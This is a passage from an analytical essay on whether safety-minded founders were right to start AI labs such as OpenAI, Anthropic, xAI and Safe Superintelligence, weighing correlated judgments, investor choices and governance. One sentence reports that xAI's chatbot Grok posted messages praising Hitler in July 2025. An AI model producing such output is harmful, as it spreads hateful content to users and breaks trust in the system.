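Google already had rivals in 2015. Facebook had its own AI lab, Baidu and Microsoft had bid tens of millions of dollars for three researchers, and people in the field had told Alexander that competition was increasing. Some large company would very likely have challenged DeepMind eventually.

A lab like OpenAI was less certain to appear, because few organisations in 2015 were openly trying to build AGI. Hassabis turned down Zuckerberg partly because Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality. OpenAI bet early on making language models much larger, while DeepMind underestimated that approach around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Without OpenAI, other labs might have taken longer to discover how well larger models worked.

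If there had been a 10% chance each year after 2015 of somebody founding a comparable lab, the chance of at least one by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, would have been 52%, and the average wait would have been ten years. At 20% a year, the chance rises to 79% and the average wait falls to five years. Nobody knows the true rate, but at either of these rates the founders' restraint would have delayed competition by years, not prevented it permanently. The value of that delay depends on whether Google and the safety researchers would have done anything useful with it.

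### Musk's lawsuit and his second thoughts

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after losing a struggle for control, and launched xAI in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal, but Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be hard to win.

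The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and a decision on that wouldn't have settled whether founding OpenAI was a mistake. Whether a lab keeps its promises doesn't determine whether it starts a race or does more good than Google would have done alone.

Two months later, Musk said in an interview with The Economist, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He said that Anthropic had come out of OpenAI and now led the field, and that these steps had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reported the same admission.

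Musk helped to start the lab and paid for much of its early work, so he was admitting that his own plan had backfired. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says he sees himself as a modern Cassandra, better than most people at predicting the future. Someone with that self-image has little to gain by admitting a bad prediction.

But he had other reasons to say it. He was planning an appeal against OpenAI and competing with it through xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had gone public six weeks before the interview, with AI central to its pitch to investors. In the same interview he praised Anthropic's Amodei and said that its founders had left OpenAI because they lost trust in Altman, so the admission did him little harm and fitted his case against a rival.

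He also said that "all roads lead to acceleration", so one could only be sad about it or "join the club". If that is true, founding OpenAI or xAI can't have made much difference. The remark helps him justify running his own lab, and it is close to Altman's argument from May 2015.

Musk can't know how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI, though he does know what he intended in 2015. His doubts at least predate the feud. In April 2016, he asked Nvidia's chief executive to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer and wrote that OpenAI's goal was to develop safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

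## What deference would have meant for Anthropic and later labs

Five years after OpenAI opened, some who had built its most powerful models left to start another lab. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. They had told the company their project would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI supported the move, and Sam Altman looked forward to collaborating with them for years.

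Anthropic's seven founders are Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. By June 2021 at least nine OpenAI employees had joined the two Amodeis, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Daniela Amodei had overseen safety and policy at OpenAI, Brown had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3, and Kaplan and McCandlish had worked on the scaling laws.

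The journalist Karen Hao later reported that Amodei wanted to build GPT-3 using all 10,000 advanced chips at once in a supercomputer Microsoft was about to deliver. At the time, a doctoral student at a top university felt lucky to have ten. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but he argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and not release it immediately, which would leave time to make it safe. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook pressed for the resources to build similar models.

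The group had already tried going fast and then waiting, and this had failed because other people controlled the release. That failure gave them a good reason to want their own company, but also a reason to doubt that going fast for the sake of safety works.

### The reasons they gave

Dario Amodei told Fortune (*Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, 2023) that the people who left believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that scaling alone would not give a model good values. They also trusted one another. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he said they wanted an organisation that could make every strategic decision with those beliefs in mind. He added that Anthropic needed large models for its safety research but "shouldn't be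 racing ahead".

Hao describes more mixed motives. Several of those who left thought Altman had let them believe they had a say over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 until it was too late to change either. Hao concluded that the split was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. The group felt rushed as well, and one of them recalled, "We're on a clock." Their scaling laws implied that training a frontier model would get steadily more expensive, so if they waited they might never be able to afford one.

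A deadline like that makes deference harder, because consulting people takes time. Everyone else thinking of starting a lab faces the same deadline, and if they all hurry, they bring forward the race they are worried about.

### Whether eleven colleagues count as eleven opinions

Anthropic's founders did more to test their reasoning than OpenAI's founders seem to have done in 2015. They had argued with the leaders of OpenAI, the lab they distrusted, and some had taken their concerns to individual board members. Eleven people who knew the technology well had also agreed to stake their careers on the new company. If their judgments were independent, they would be strong evidence that founding the company was a good idea.

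Anthropic's founders were far from independent of one another. Daniela Amodei described them as "highly aligned around a very coherent vision". Many had worked together at OpenAI or Google Brain, several were physicists, and they had discussed AI safety together for years. Her brother Dario said they weren't "all clones of the same person", but the differences he mentioned were in which kinds of safety research excited them. They all agreed that scaling and safety both mattered.

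If every pair of people in a group of n has errors with correlation ρ, their average opinion is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. The table applies this to eleven people who all put the lab's value at +1.5. As in the earlier example, a typical lab is worth zero, and true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent opinions | Best estimate of the lab's value |
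|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | +1.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | +0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | +0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 |

If colleagues' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the judgment of a thousand of them would be worth less than that of two independent people. Amodei made the same point about safety methods in the Future of Life Institute interview. Two methods that each catch 90% of a model's bad behaviour together miss 1% of it if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if they both miss the same cases. The founders' checks on one another mostly had the same blind spots.

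The table is also too favorable, because the people who leave together are the ones who agree. Suppose 100 employees independently judged whether a breakaway lab would be good, when it would actually do one unit of harm. About 16 would wrongly approve, and there is a 93% chance that at least eleven would. The approval of eleven people is therefore almost no evidence about the lab unless one also knows what the others thought.

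Some of the others were well placed to judge. None of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team at the time of the split went to Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI when a colleague later counted. Paul Christiano, who led the team, left around the same time, but not to join Anthropic. This counts against Anthropic less than it may seem to, because people who worried about safety worked all over OpenAI, including on Olah's team, which studied the inner workings of models. People can also stay in a job for reasons unrelated to the merits of a rival.

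A founder correcting for all this would have counted the group's agreement as one or two independent opinions and asked Christiano's team why they weren't joining. The founder could easily still have judged the lab worth starting, but with much less confidence than eleven signatures suggest.

### What a vote would have decided in 2021

OpenAI's staff would probably have voted against a new frontier lab, since they were losing colleagues to it and would have to compete with it. Their votes should be discounted as much as DeepMind's objections to OpenAI. Altman's public support doesn't show that he would have voted for a frontier competitor, because OpenAI described the project as a research group with little interest in products.

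Outside safety researchers had less to lose. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum discussion from the time, one reader thought worse of OpenAI after learning that Clark and Olah were leaving too, and another wondered what alignment research would be left at OpenAI. Nobody in the discussion objected to a new lab, but it began with somebody asking what the project was, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that readers approved of what Anthropic became.

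Better evidence comes from a critic, Remmelt Ellen, who argues that Anthropic's founders sped up AI and used safety to justify it. He also writes that the safety community broadly supported them, with prominent members advising engineers to apply for jobs and the wealthiest members investing. A vote among safety researchers in 2021 would therefore probably have favoured Anthropic, so its founders could have followed the principle of conformity and still started the company.

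But the voters would have been approving a particular plan. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whom Altman had once proposed as a guardian of OpenAI's technology, believed after talking to Amodei that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees later said this had been a priority but never a commitment. By April 2023 the company was pitching investors on a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available, at a cost of $1 billion. Some safety researchers learned of the new plan from a leak to a news site. A founder who relies on other people's approval should ask for it again when the plan changes that much.

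Opinion had become more divided by then:

- In notes last updated in July 2023, Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, still listed as open questions how the company had accelerated AI and how far it was helping to avoid a catastrophe.
- The careers charity 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that make AI more capable. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* prints eleven replies, which the charity thinks probably cover the range of views in the field.
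- The charity revised its advice on working at frontier companies in May 2024 because the previous year's events had made it more concerned. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, summarise their overall view as "it's complicated".

These opinions are mostly about taking a job at a lab, and someone could think it wrong to found a lab but useful to work at an existing one. They also came after ChatGPT, so they can't show what people would have told a founder in 2021. They do suggest that the same electorate might have voted differently three years later.

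### The investors who said yes, and one who said no

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to AI safety, led the round. Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part. The company said it would spend the money on developing large AI systems and expected to focus on research at first. But Amodei said Anthropic aimed to build more capable systems and deploy them, which went beyond what OpenAI had mentioned five months earlier.

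Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, was among those invited to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, but he declined. He didn't want to signal that another AI lab was a good idea, or that he expected Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. He had read a private document of Amodei's about scaling, and thought it would be bad manners to discuss its contents publicly. As far as he remembers, he first mentioned his refusal publicly in 2023.

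The list of investors was public in 2021, but there was no list of people who had refused. Wei Dai's reasons for refusing would have been useful to somebody deciding whether to join.

Tallinn and Ellen later argued online about whether it would have mattered if Tallinn had refused too. Ellen thought Anthropic would have found it harder to start without him and Moskovitz, and harder still if the wider safety community had withheld its support. Tallinn replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the beginning, perhaps at a better price. He thought the founders chose safety-minded investors to keep the profit motive from shaping their early strategy. If he is right, refusing would not have stopped the company and would have made it more commercial.

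Ellen largely conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere. Schmidt's investment in the first round supports this, as do the sums famous researchers have raised since, although investors in early 2021 had not yet seen ChatGPT.

Refusal by safety-minded investors seems to have had the best chance of working through its effect on recruiting. Another participant in a related discussion argued that most of Anthropic's early talent joined because safety people seemed to endorse it. Tallinn thought it plausible that safety-minded investors had helped with hiring but wasn't sure. Anthropic could have replaced the money, but few researchers could train a frontier model and also cared about safety, and many of them knew the investors' reputations. A united refusal might have left Anthropic smaller and slower. Ellen acknowledged that it would also have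 alienated the founders and ended the safety community's influence over them.

Tallinn's further defence is that he gives his profits to AI safety. If refusing to invest had a 10% chance of stopping a lab that does one unit of harm, refusing would be worth 0.1 units, and investing would be better if the grants it paid for did more good than that. He admitted that he often can't tell whether a grant does good or harm. He also admitted that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money might arrive too late if AI advances quickly. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should make its shares easier to sell.

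He also accepted that the criticism is fair if one asks what everyone in his position should do rather than what one investor can change. If all the safety-minded investors reason that the lab will get funded anyway, they all invest, and their money and reputations help ensure that it does. Wei Dai doesn't rely on that argument. He doubts that different people's decisions are connected closely enough for one person to reason as if choosing for everyone, and he refused because he didn't want to take part in something he thought was dangerous.

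A founder shouldn't treat money from investors like these as a vote in favour of the lab. Tallinn thought the company would exist with or without him, so his investment showed that he preferred to be involved. An interest in safety doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Anthropic reported that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led its second funding round. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

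Ordinary investors are even less likely to object. Tallinn said that outside AI he could hardly remember anyone worrying that a startup might be bad for the world. At one event he heard leading technology executives say they wanted to create "lots of externalities", as though side effects on other people could only be good.

### How Anthropic has fared

Anthropic has done better as a business than its first investors could have expected. It priced its shares at $83 each in November 2026, and Open Magazine put its value at $1.5 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of that, and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

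The seven founders each own about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, each stake is worth almost $20 billion. The founders have promised to give most of it away, and nobody could have counted on such wealth in early 2021, so the wealth is poor evidence about why they started. It matters more for their decisions now, because a person who would lose billions by stopping is a less reliable judge of whether to stop, even if they plan to donate the money.

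The founders have also kept the final say. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders, can appoint directors. But Mowshowitz concludes from the company's October filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. So the people who judged in 2021 that the world needed their lab will mostly decide whether the world still needs it.

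Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research, and that, apart from the embedded evaluators, slowing down had to involve the whole industry. Anthropic did delay a training run on its own a month later. But holding back is a much bigger sacrifice now than it was in 2022, when Amodei kept the first Claude private and the company had about 50 employees.

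Anthropic's growth shows that people asked to approve a small research lab may in effect be approving one of the most powerful companies in the world, so a founder consulting others should ask them about the company the lab would become if it succeeded. That growth doesn't settle whether founding Anthropic was a mistake, because a lab this large could still be better than whatever would have taken its place.

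### xAI and the letter calling for a pause

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had founded xAI earlier that month, and he announced it in July, before the six months were up.

On a charitable reading, Musk wanted everyone to stop but refused to stop alone, which is roughly Anthropic's position today. And a new company with no model as strong as GPT-4 wasn't breaking the letter's terms. But an existing lab that stops alone gives up its place to a competitor, whereas Musk had no place to give up and could have held back by not starting a company.

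In this case, the remedies all count against starting another lab. The thousands of people who signed the letter could have served as a panel of people worried about AI, and it is hard to imagine most of them approving another frontier lab that spring. A corrected estimate would have taken account of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders all said they were worried about safety too. Musk also had direct evidence about his own judgment, because he had already helped start one lab as a safer alternative to Google and had fallen out with it. Sharing his reasoning with rivals might have achieved something, but he was in a bitter dispute with the most important of them.

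xAI quickly built competitive models, but it has done less to show that it is more careful than others. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted messages praising Hitler, for which the company apologised. If a safer lab was the purpose, the case for xAI is weaker than the case for Anthropic, which can at least point to a safety framework that other companies copied.

### Safe Superintelligence and the plan not to compete

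Ilya Sutskever drew a different lesson from OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This plan answers much of the objection to new labs, because a lab with no products gives its competitors no launches to match, and its researchers don't have to spend time pleasing customers.

The plan addresses only part of the problem, since the company also promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible, and it competes for chips and researchers like any other lab. The plan also has a drawback. Companies that release a series of products learn from millions of users how their models fail, and outsiders can test those models. A lab that keeps everything private until the end loses most of those checks, unless it invites evaluators in.

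A panel of sceptics might still have approved this lab more readily than xAI. It is small and, on FutureSearch's forecasts, years from a frontier model, so it may never be close enough to the frontier to make the race much worse. But a lab that far behind can't do much good by winning either, so its value depends on its research, which the public can't judge if the lab doesn't publish it. A founder correcting for the curse would probably have estimated the lab's value as close to zero. In that case the best advice is to start with the safety research and reconsider before training a frontier model.

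The company has kept to its plan so far, though Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, left for Meta in 2025. Its investors have put in about $160 million per employee. They will eventually want a return, which will test the company's independence from commercial pressure.

### The labs of 2025 and 2026

Most of the founders who followed describe scientific or commercial aims:

- **Thinking Machines Lab:** Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, launched it in February 2025 to make AI easier to understand and to adapt to people's own needs. It raised $2 billion in its first round. Murati's team promised to share safety practices and help outside researchers, but gave wider access as the main purpose.
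- **Ineffable Intelligence:** David Silver wants to build systems that learn from their own experience, by trial and error, instead of mainly from human writing.
- **Mirendil and Noeri:** Mirendil builds tools that speed up AI research, and Noeri works on AI that improves itself.

Strictly, the curse applies to people who act for the common good and misjudge it. Sutskever, Anthropic's founders and, by their own account, OpenAI's founders fit that description, and Musk fits it in part. Founders drawn by the science or the market never claimed that their lab would make the world safer, so liability or a licence would affect them more than an imaginary vote.

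These labs still matter to a founder who does care about safety. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, a second lab could plausibly have ended a monopoly, but a safety-minded founder in 2026 would be joining several frontier labs and many well-funded newcomers. Each new lab strengthens the founder's main premise, that AI is coming anyway, but makes it less likely that one more careful lab will change how it arrives. Mirendil's tools also weaken the argument that a careful lab can hold back some of its progress, because others will be able to buy tools that get them to the same result faster.

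### Leaving Anthropic to start again

*It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' Day post on a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, jokes about the next step in the sequence. Its anonymous narrator complains that Anthropic is rushing ahead without a good plan. Sure that "literally no one has ever suggested this before", the narrator urges the company's worried staff to resign and found a lab that will reach AGI before the less careful ones. A non-profit board with the power to fire the chief executive will oversee the new lab, and a large technology company will provide the computers without interfering. The lab will also have a voluntary safety policy, with some "wiggle room" in case the race gets too competitive.

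Each of these ideas comes from the history of OpenAI or Anthropic. The joke works because the argument for leaving is as good as it was in 2015 and 2021. The staff might be more careful than their employer, and the other labs might be worse, so a sincere version would be hard to refute on its own terms.

An argument that would have supported founding OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 will support founding another lab whenever careful people lose faith in an existing one, whether or not the new lab would turn out better. Founders can at least look at how earlier attempts went. Laplace's rule estimates a chance from a short record by adding one success and one failure to those observed. By 2021, two labs with safety-minded founders, DeepMind and OpenAI, had ended up under leaders or owners whom the next group of founders distrusted. The rule would have given a third lab a 25% chance of avoiding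 the same fate. It gives a fourth lab a 20% chance if Anthropic counts as a failure and 40% if it counts as a success. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but they don't justify the near-certainty that founders tend to have.

To justify more confidence than the record supports, a founder needs evidence that earlier founders, who were also sincere, couldn't have offered. As an invented example, suppose one in five such labs would stay careful, and nearly all founders promise that theirs will. Hearing the promise leaves the chance that a lab will stay careful at about 20%. If 60% of the founders whose labs would stay careful would give outsiders an irrevocable power to close the lab, but only 15% of the others would, then seeing a founder do so raises the chance to 50%. A commitment is informative only if people who would later break their word are reluctant to make it.

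Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic passed a test like that. OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, but he was back within days because staff and investors took his side. Anthropic's founders can overrule its trust with their employees' help. Anyone who leaves to start another lab could set written conditions for closing it and let people the founders can't replace judge whether those conditions have been met. They could also seek approval in advance from a panel that includes researchers who have refused to work at frontier companies. If they refused these terms, they would be asking for the same trust that OpenAI and Anthropic asked for.

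Passing the test wouldn't be enough to justify founding a lab, because even a lab that stayed careful might do harm by adding to the race. A group would have the strongest case if it had a working safety method that no existing lab would use and that could be demonstrated only by training a frontier model. It could show the method to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first. If one of them adopted it, another lab wouldn't be needed, and if all three refused, the founders could offer the panel evidence beyond their own good intentions.
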